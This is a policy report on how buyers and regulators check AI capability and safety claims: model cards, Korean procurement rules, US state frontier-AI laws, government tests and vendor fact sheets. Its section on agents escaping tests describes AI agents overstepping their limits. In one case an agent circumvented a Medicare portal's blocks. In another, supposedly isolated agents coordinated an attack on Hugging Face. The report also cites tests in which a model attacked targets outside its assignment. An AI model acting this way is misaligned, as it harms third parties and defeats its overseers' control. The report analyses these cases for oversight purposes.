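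The US HTI-1 rule covers tools that use patterns in training data to make predictions or recommendations, such as a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers do not have to include such tools in their software, but those that do must give users enough technical information to judge whether the tool is fair, valid, effective and safe. The rule calls the items of information "source attributes", and people often call the full set a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to supply them.

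The out-of-scope entry is useful because suppliers rarely volunteer it. A hospital can learn from it, for example, that a tool is not for patients under 18, which an accuracy figure would not show. But the rule lets developers mark some other fields as unavailable, including the one for validation on outside data. A hospital that finds nobody has validated a tool elsewhere would have to test it itself or accept the risk. Certification checks whether the software can show the fields, but does not repeat the study behind a figure.

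The information may also come too late to affect a purchase. HIMSS describes it as available to end users by "direct display, drill down, or link out" from the software, and those users are mostly clinicians at a hospital that has already bought the system. Replacing a health record system is slow and expensive, so a poor model card for one sepsis alert is unlikely to make a hospital change supplier. The hospital could more realistically switch the alert off. That would be an effect on the fourth rung, but outsiders would have almost no way to see it.

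There is little evidence that hospitals used the cards. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a self-published guide, claims that the rule led several academic medical centres to adopt the model card format for their own AI governance, but gives no figures. It also recommends that hospitals require the documentation before accepting a clinical AI tool. The guide treats hospitals as required to document tools they build themselves, which is doubtful because the rule regulates developers who seek certification.

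ONC now wants to "fully remove" the model card requirements through a proposed rule called HTI-5, described in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The requirements remain in force for now, but ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* has the removal taking effect as soon as a final rule does. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC in February about the planned removal, comparing the cards to a nutrition label.

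The first reason is weaker than it sounds because ONC published the proposal only about a year after developers had to comply, which left little time to study whether the cards changed decisions. So far, proof is lacking mostly because of a lack of research. But supporters of the cards have no study to cite either, and the comparison to nutrition labels assumes that buyers can choose a different product.

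### Preference for assessed products in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first fully implemented AI law of its general kind. The Act uses the term "high-impact AI", as US federal policy does, but has its own list of areas, including hiring, loan reviews, medical devices, drinking water and decisions by public bodies.

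Suppliers of these systems must plan how to manage risk and explain results, provide human oversight, and keep documents that verify what they did. Unlike the EU's Article 15, these requirements do not include a declared accuracy figure. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

Unlike the EU's act, the Act tries to steer public purchasing directly. Under Article 35, suppliers "shall endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effects on people's fundamental rights before providing it, and state agencies must give "priority consideration" to products that have undergone an assessment. Article 30 gives a similar preference to high-impact products with outside verification or certification. On paper, these preferences go straight to the third rung, where the buyer chooses a different supplier.

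The Article 35 preference has two weaknesses as a check on claims. A product qualifies if its supplier had an assessment, even if the result was bad. The assessment also concerns rights rather than performance, so a benefits-eligibility tool could earn the preference with a careful account of who might suffer from its mistakes but no reliable error rate. The certification preference looks more useful, but certification is voluntary. Park notes that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the government in 2025 not to make external certification or verification mandatory.

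Park mainly criticizes the law's choice of whom to protect. Under the ministry's rules, developers and distributors owe duties to "users", including companies that buy AI to use on other people. Park argues that many of these buyers control how the system operates and could protect themselves by contract, while the people the system affects get little protection beyond the impact assessment. The criticism seems right for a large bank but less so for a small town, which has hardly any bargaining power over a vendor.

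A later amendment added a preference that could compete with the other two. Article 16 of the draft decree has state agencies give priority to AI products as such when they buy goods or services, according to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI, or if the ministry adds it to a list. The government approved the final decree on 14 July, to take effect on 21 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

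The association's confirmation checks whether a product contains any AI, which suppliers sometimes claim falsely, but not how well the AI works. An agency choosing between an unassessed AI tool and an ordinary database that does the same job more reliably would have a legal reason to lean towards the AI.

None of the three preferences is yet known to have decided an award. The ministry issued its guidelines on impact assessment only on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment*, so few suppliers can have had an assessment to show in the first months. The Act also gives "priority consideration" no fixed weight, so an agency could meet it with extra points in the scoring, a tie-break, or a sentence in the file saying that it considered the matter.

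## Claims about dangerous capabilities and containment

Claims about hiring tools and chatbots usually concern accuracy and bias. Developers of the most powerful models also tell the public whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. California has required these developers to publish their assessments since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Article 55 of the EU AI Act addresses similar risks.

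The three state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so these duties affect only a few companies. A bank or city that buys a product built on one of these models has no duties under the laws, though it may rely on what the developer published.

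### A danger threshold and a safeguard

Developers usually write down a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and test each new model against it. If the model stays below the threshold, they claim that it lacks the capability. If it reaches the threshold, or they can't be sure, they add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and claim that the safeguards will work.

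A developer testing its model for dangerous capabilities benefits from a low score, unlike the vendor of a housing chatbot, who wants a high score and so has reason to test carefully. The developer can get a low score by making a few half-hearted attempts. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and without it a dangerous model can look safe. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, just as it is for a containment claim.

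Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could give substantial help to a capable group planning harm. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These statements are compatible if CB-2 requires more than significant help to a capable group. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, weighed the evidence and announced the result, and readers can't tell from "not crossed" how close the model came.

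If the model without safeguards can help attackers, the case for letting customers use it depends on containment, meaning that the filters and access limits must hold up against people trying to beat them.

Testing can support that claim only up to a point, because 1,000 attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%. Developers now run their models far more often than that. When OpenAI searched its own records for misbehaving agents in 2026, it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even a failure rate of one in 100 million, which is 300,000 times lower than 1,000 tests can establish, would produce about ten containment failures in a billion runs.

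### What developers must publish

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws, and the other two borrow heavily from it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, uses third parties to assess risk, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

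Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. Every frontier developer must list the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A large developer that involved no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by reporting that it involved none.

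SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A bank worried that an AI agent will send customer records to the wrong person won't necessarily learn anything about that risk from the transparency report, because the harm is too small to count as catastrophic.

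Developers must also assess the risk of using their own models internally. They send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

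Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The public gets summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a buyer might see less under the Code than under SB 53, even though the regulator sees more.

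The table compares the four regimes. The state details come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
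| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and a redacted audit report |
| Outside check | Qualified independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
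| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The states shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code, a developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter for some time, since few organisations can do this work.

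### The Illinois audit and other outside checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the new law with the California, New York and EU rules, which rely largely on documents that developers write about themselves. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have experience of frontier-model safety, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

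The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state.

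The auditor checks compliance with the Act, including whether the developer followed its own framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have experts attack the safeguards for 200 hours before each release. An auditor can confirm from timesheets and logs that they did so and that the developer recorded what they found. This wouldn't show whether 200 hours was enough, and a developer that promised only 20 hours would have an easier audit. In this respect the audit resembles a management-system certificate, though its report will be more detailed and partly public.

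Review by someone with access to the test records should still catch some false claims. If a developer wrote "we test every model for misuse" but skipped a model, it would have to hide the omission from the reviewer, which is much harder than leaving it out of a system card.

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from developers.

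California considered requiring this kind of check but left it out of its AI safety law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. Another California bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct.

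The proposed auditor register would help buyers check whether an auditor is genuine, but it would not require developers to hire one. SB 813's protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the bill's value would depend on how strictly the state supervised certifiers.

Developers have also made promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the developer while it trains and tests models. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord cannot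 be enforced in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

The accord can't replace the Illinois audit either. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that equivalent also requires independent audits.

Embedded evaluators could be the most useful of these checks for containment claims, because they could watch tests as they happen, while a yearly auditor would mostly read about them afterwards. But under a pledge, the developer would still choose the evaluators, decide what they may see and approve what they publish. Before relying on the arrangement at all, a buyer would want to know whether evaluators can publish a finding that the developer dislikes.

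### The price of a false statement

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested honestly with a weak method and wrongly reported a model as safe would probably be protected, at least if other developers used the same method.

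The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the clause covers, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, though several violations could add up to more.

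In the EU, the Commission can fine developers that give it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. The fine has two limits, €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, which are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. The rule protects buyers only indirectly, because it covers what developers tell the Commission, not what they tell buyers.

In California and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a buyer that chose a model because of a false safety claim would need to rely on its contract or on consumer-protection law. Even the attorney general would have trouble proving a case, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The Illinois audit reports, though redacted, might give the attorney general a starting point.

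### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, do much of the official testing of frontier models. Both focus on abilities that matter for national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and on how easily people can bypass a model's safeguards. Developers give them access voluntarily, often before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

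In September 2026 AISI published results from tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

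The 29.2% figure isn't an estimate of the chance that a buyer's own agent will attack someone, because the customers' version has filters and a simulation can include openings that a real network lacks. But the fourfold rise is useful to a bank deciding how much of its network an agent may reach. It suggests that a more capable model may also be more likely to go beyond its instructions, and that the bank should not rely on the filters alone.

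In September 2025, CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. A buyer could act on a gap that large, especially since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test. But CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so a careful buyer would want the test repeated. The result also applies only to the models tested, which their developers have since replaced.

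Neither institute certifies models or sets a pass mark for buyers. A government result can give a buyer reason to avoid a model or limit its use. The lack of a bad result means very little, because the institutes don't publish everything they find, may report some findings only to the developer, and may not have tested the version on sale, which the developer can change after the test.

### Agents that got out during tests

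In 2026 several developers found that agents under test had reached other organisations' real systems. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

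Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models was Mythos 5, whose system card Anthropic had published in June.

The case with the fullest public record involved an online portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines and first used the portal normally. When the portal blocked some information, the agent found a way around the blocks. It gained access to public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

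Documents tabled in Australia's parliament in November allowed Information Age to reconstruct the timeline, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides for tips from the public |
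| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the breach, and another 29 days to notify the organisation its agent had broken into. Services Australia hadn't detected the breach by then. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to include that failure.

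These cases show that developers overestimated their ability to keep a model inside a test and notice when it left. OpenAI didn't find the Australian breach until it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. The cases don't show that the safeguards on products such as ChatGPT failed. The agent in Australia was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A buyer has reason to be sceptical when one of these developers claims that a product "cannot" act outside set limits, particularly if the evidence comes from tests in an environment that agents have escaped before.

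### Which rules could have exposed the gap

SB 53 was in force when the agent entered the portal, but it probably didn't oblige OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent in Australia got round the portal's controls rather than OpenAI's. A lawyer could argue more strongly that the Hugging Face case qualifies, because agents there communicated when OpenAI thought it had isolated them, but would still have to show both deception and the higher risk.

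Legislators deliberately widened this gap. The Assembly committee's list of late changes includes narrowing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Companies don't have to report near misses in these categories, though near misses are the best early evidence that a containment claim is wrong.

If the breach had counted, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the 72-hour limit in the New York and Illinois laws would have run out on 15 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI's email came on 10 September. But faster reporting to a state agency wouldn't have alerted Services Australia, because the California agency keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymised totals once a year. None of the four regimes requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into.

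Transparency reports wouldn't have helped either. A developer must publish one when it releases a model to others, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the model in Australia was unreleased. SB 53 does cover unreleased models through the confidential summaries of internal risk and through the framework, which must describe how the developer manages a model that gets around oversight. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, but a vague promise, such as to "monitor internal use appropriately", is hard to break. Developers that make specific promises are therefore more exposed to fines.

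If the Illinois audit had been in force, it would have had a fair chance of finding the underlying problem. An auditor assessing internal controls could have asked who reviews the network activity of agents in training, and how soon. If nobody did so routinely, the report should have recorded a weakness before any outsider was affected. But the auditor would have had to think of asking, because the Act doesn't mention network activity or test environments.

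Embedded evaluators with access to live logs might have seen the activity. They would have needed automated monitoring to find it among billions of runs, though, and a developer with good automated monitoring might have caught this breach without them. The evaluators would mainly have made it harder for the company to wait 29 days before telling anyone.

Australia is now considering rules aimed at this kind of case. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November 2026. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans a bill in 2027 and an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties and independently evaluate models. The review recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting but sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18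 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), so The Standard's headline overstates the policy. For now, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, developers decide whether to tell the victim.

### What buyers did next

The Australian government's publicly reported responses to the breach concern its own technology and its powers as a regulator, not what it buys. It set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and complained to Altman. The minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that departments also had to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems. There is no public record of a department suspending an AI contract, adding a term on notification or turning down a supplier because of the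 breach.

OpenAI made its concessions without any contract requiring them. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would notify affected parties immediately in future, monitor the training of new models more closely, and check its agents' testing back to November 2025. These promises carry political weight, but buyers can't sue over them.

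The legal consequences for OpenAI also look slight. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a weaker source because it is a repost on a news aggregator.

There is even less evidence from large companies and banks, none of which appears to have announced ending or rewriting a contract because of the 2026 breaches. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year did affect purchases, but it was about the company's restrictions on military use.

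A lack of announcements is weak evidence that nothing happened, because companies rarely publicise refusals and many contracts will not have come up for renewal since July. A bank could also have reduced an agent's access to its systems without changing the contract.

Still, there are reasons to expect a small effect. In the Medicare case, the organisation that suffered the breach wasn't acting as OpenAI's customer, so it had no purchase to cancel. Buyers worried about containment also had no obvious alternative supplier, since Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Australia's leaders did not want to push the developers away either. HeadTopics reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argued that Australia could not run away from the technology and had to engage with the companies to shape it.

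Some lawyers expect the new state laws to reach buyers through their suppliers. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, predicted that most New York businesses would escape direct regulation but might be affected through vendor diligence, the checks a company makes on a supplier before signing. They wrote before the legislature amended the Act and a year before it takes effect, so this is still a forecast. But the documents these checks would rely on are starting to appear. A buyer can already ask which developer's model a product runs on, read that developer's framework, and ask the vendor what happens if the developer discovers a breach.

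Public purchasing records would be the best place to look for a later effect. Australian federal agencies publish notices of their contracts, so a cancelled AI contract might appear there. Stronger evidence would be a tender issued after September 2026 that required an AI supplier to report unauthorised access by its agents within a fixed number of hours.

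## What suppliers write when buyers ask for documents

Developers write frameworks and system cards for the general public, but a city that wants to know how well a vendor's chatbot works has to ask the vendor. Many US local governments now do this with the same form, the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, an association of public bodies. Researchers have studied the completed forms, so there is some evidence of what vendors disclose to buyers who ask when no law requires an answer.

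### A form with 23 questions

According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, the group formed after companies hesitated to answer questions about privacy and data use from city staff in San José, California, in 2023. Other agencies had the same experience, and about 50 of them met that November. In March 2024 the coalition published the FactSheet and template AI policies. Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, reports that more than 900 agencies had joined by April 2026, when San José's council voted to make the coalition an independent non-profit.

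Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, write that more than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors use the form, but they collected only 39 completed copies from the coalition in October 2025. Many member agencies may never have used the form, though some vendors may have sent their copies straight to a city.

The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, and the vendor types whatever it likes into a text box under each. Several of the questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* bear directly on a claim like "90% response accuracy":

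- what data the vendor used to test the system, and under what conditions
- what the performance metrics are, and the system's current level on them
- when the system performs poorly, and what kinds of errors it can make
- whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study

A vendor that answered all of these questions fully would supply most of the information missing from the bare 90% figure. The form has no question about the number of test items or about a baseline, such as how often the city's own staff get the answer right. It also has a question about which data protection frameworks vendors comply with. The example given is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has no certificate.

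Kuehnert and colleagues report that the coalition mainly checks that sheets are complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate. In practice, a vendor has to submit a sheet to join the coalition or sell to its members. These rules give vendors a reason to fill in the boxes, but little reason to write anything informative.

### What the 39 sheets contained

Two of the researchers separately scored every sheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

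Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for. Sixteen of the 39 sheets got the top mark for describing use and its limits, including clear descriptions of tools for handling building permits and spotting run-down property. For training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark, 10 the middle and 7 the top. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Answers about governance were thin too. Some vendors left the box blank, gave a broken link or wrote that their process was still "in progress".

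The answers about testing were the weakest, as the rubric's marks for performance show:

| Mark | What the vendor provides | Example from the sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information about testing, or reassurance without specifics | A chatbot with "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without a method | A chatbot with a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% |
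| 3 | Method, results, who did the testing, and when the vendor tests again | None |

Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no number. A few vendors, for instance, named word error rate, a standard measure for speech recognition, without stating their own rate. The vendors that did give results often described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat the test or compare two products on the same questions.

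The paper says in one place that 22 sheets got the lowest mark for evaluation and in another that 21 did, and the appendix has no totals to check against. This may be a mistake, or one sheet may have contained a figure that the researchers did not think worth a higher mark. Either way, more than half of the sheets got the lowest mark.

Under this rubric, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" is one of the better answers because it contains a number. It would get a 2, the same as the chatbot with 79.5% precision. But the chatbot's vendor counted an answer as precise only if it was correct and addressed the user's question, and it admitted that the chatbot was below its target. A purchasing officer who compared only the two percentages would prefer the 90%, although the other vendor had told the city more and might have the better product.

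Some vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A police chief or a housing manager may care more about this than about a technical score, but it is still a capability claim and needs a baseline (who wrote the reports before, and how long they took). The figure also leaves out how many of the faster reports contained mistakes.

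The reviewers, experts in AI governance, judged whether a sheet gave enough evidence to interpret its technical claims. Buyers might have scored the sheets differently. A city clerk who only needs to know whether a product handles permits could be satisfied with a sheet that scored 1 on training data, and another might take "high accuracy" at face value. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews in seven cities, found that staff struggle to interpret vendors' answers. The expert scores therefore probably overstate how much a typical buyer would learn from the better sheets.

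The sample may also overstate how much vendors disclose, because vendors that join a coalition for responsible AI are probably more willing to disclose than vendors in general. But they wrote these sheets for a partly public registry, and they might tell a single buyer more in private.

### Why vendors leave things out

The researchers also interviewed nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public agencies, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Vendors gave three main reasons for withholding information.

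One was public-records law, which lets anyone ask a US public body for its documents, and these may include a vendor's answers. A vendor told the interviewers that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". The GovAI Coalition's version of the form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, adds to this worry by stating that the coalition may publish vendors' answers.

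Competition was another reason, because vendors regard their prompts, rules of thumb and ways of adapting a model as what sets them apart. Small companies without lawyers were especially cautious about writing these down.

The last reason was that vendors often can't see inside the models they build on. Some vendors described themselves as integrators and wrote that performance depends on the customer's data and prompts. Several suggested replacing some of the open questions with a checklist of common models, because "everyone is using GPT".

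These reasons explain the gaps on training data and methods much better than they explain the missing test results. A vendor can put 500 housing questions to its own chatbot and count the right answers without seeing inside GPT. Publishing "430 out of 500" would show rivals and customers how good the product is, but would reveal nothing about its prompts. Vendors that give no number may therefore have a poor result, or may never have run a proper test. The sheets don't show which, and a buyer should probably worry about both.

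Vendors also had a reason to treat the form as advertising. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Not every buyer wanted more detail. A finance specialist for a small city said they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

Many vendors still leave the box for test results empty. If buyers treated an empty box as bad news, vendors with decent results would publish them to stand out, and soon only vendors with bad results would leave it empty. One likely explanation for why this hasn't happened is that a city that ruled out every vendor without a test result would, going by these sheets, lose more than half of its candidates. Another is that nobody checks the numbers, so a vendor with a real 85% gains little by publishing it next to a rival's invented 95%.

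### Whether a compulsory form would do better

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has proposed that state governments make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing an AI contract. However, a vendor could meet that condition by writing "high accuracy based on internal validation tests", unless someone had the job of rejecting that answer.

Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether requiring disclosure produces better information. They suggest comparing the FactSheet with the EU's AI Act, which will make documentation mandatory, and with New York City's bias audits, where the rules fix the metric in advance. New York's approach has the advantage that employers can't substitute a general statement about fairness for the impact ratios.

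The coalition could borrow that idea without any new law. The form could replace its open question about performance with boxes for the number of test questions, the number the system got right, who wrote them, which version the vendor tested and the date. Vendors could fill these in without giving away their methods, and an empty box would be much easier to notice than a vague paragraph. But one set of boxes suits a chatbot better than a pothole detector, so the coalition would need several versions of the form. Vendors could still make up the numbers.

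### The case for a weak answer

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet fails as a test of quality but can still work as the start of a conversation. If a vendor writes that results "totally depend on the use case," the city learns very little, but it can then describe its own use and ask for results on that. The researchers think vendors will share more as trust grows, and that a short public form can't replace that process.

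The study's best example comes from a privacy specialist at a city agency. The vendor "felt safe in the relationship" and did not see the questions as a trap, so it answered as well as it could, though imperfectly, and the two sides went on to improve the system together. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's authors, advises agencies to judge a sheet by whether it gives them enough to start a discussion, and advises vendors to stop writing it like a brochure.

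This has some merit. Follow-up questions take little effort, and some of the vendors' reasons for not answering on a public form don't apply in a meeting. A buyer can also quickly find out by phone whether a vendor has any test results.

But the argument fits some purchases better than others. When a city runs a competitive tender, it usually has to treat bidders equally, and a friendly exchange with one can lead the others to complain. A vendor feels safe if a poor answer won't count against it, but poor answers have to count if the evidence is going to affect who wins. Conversations also take time, and a city with one purchasing officer and ten bids may end up talking only to the vendor it already likes. It is also harder to hold a vendor to what it says in a meeting than to what it writes down, unless the city puts the answer in the contract, for which the coalition has a separate model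 addendum.

The evidence for the conversational approach is also thinner than the evidence against the form as a quality test, because it rests on interviewees' accounts of their own dealings rather than on marks for 39 documents. The researchers volunteered inside the coalition for months and ran the study in partnership with its leaders. This got them interviews that outsiders would have struggled to get, and it doesn't seem to have softened their marks, but it may have made them readier to find a use for the form. They didn't compare agencies that followed up on weak answers with agencies that didn't, so it is unknown whether following up helped agencies learn more or buy better products.

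The study advises the GovAI Coalition, which had been considering a "stamp of approval" for vendors, not to base any certificate of quality on vendors' FactSheet answers alone. It recommends that cities combine the form with independent audits, pilots or tests, and that they tell each other how products worked out. The coalition's plan for its vendor registry already described a section, visible only to agencies, where they could review the AI systems they had used. A frank review from another city's housing department would be more useful than most of the 39 sheets, because the reviewer has nothing to sell.

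### From the form to the purchase

The FactSheet is good evidence for the weakest kind of effect on purchasing. Public bodies now request documents that few of them requested before 2024, and at least some vendors supply them. The study shows little beyond that, because it did not follow any purchase from the sheet to the signed contract. It does not count the cities that ranked a vendor lower for leaving a box empty, or that decided not to buy.

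The interviewers asked agency staff whether the form had ever discouraged a vendor from bidding, and the paper reports no such case. Any cases would be easy to miss, because a vendor that decides not to bid does not appear in the scoring records. The effect could also be a bad one, since the vendors that drop out might be small companies that can't spare the staff time rather than those with something to hide.

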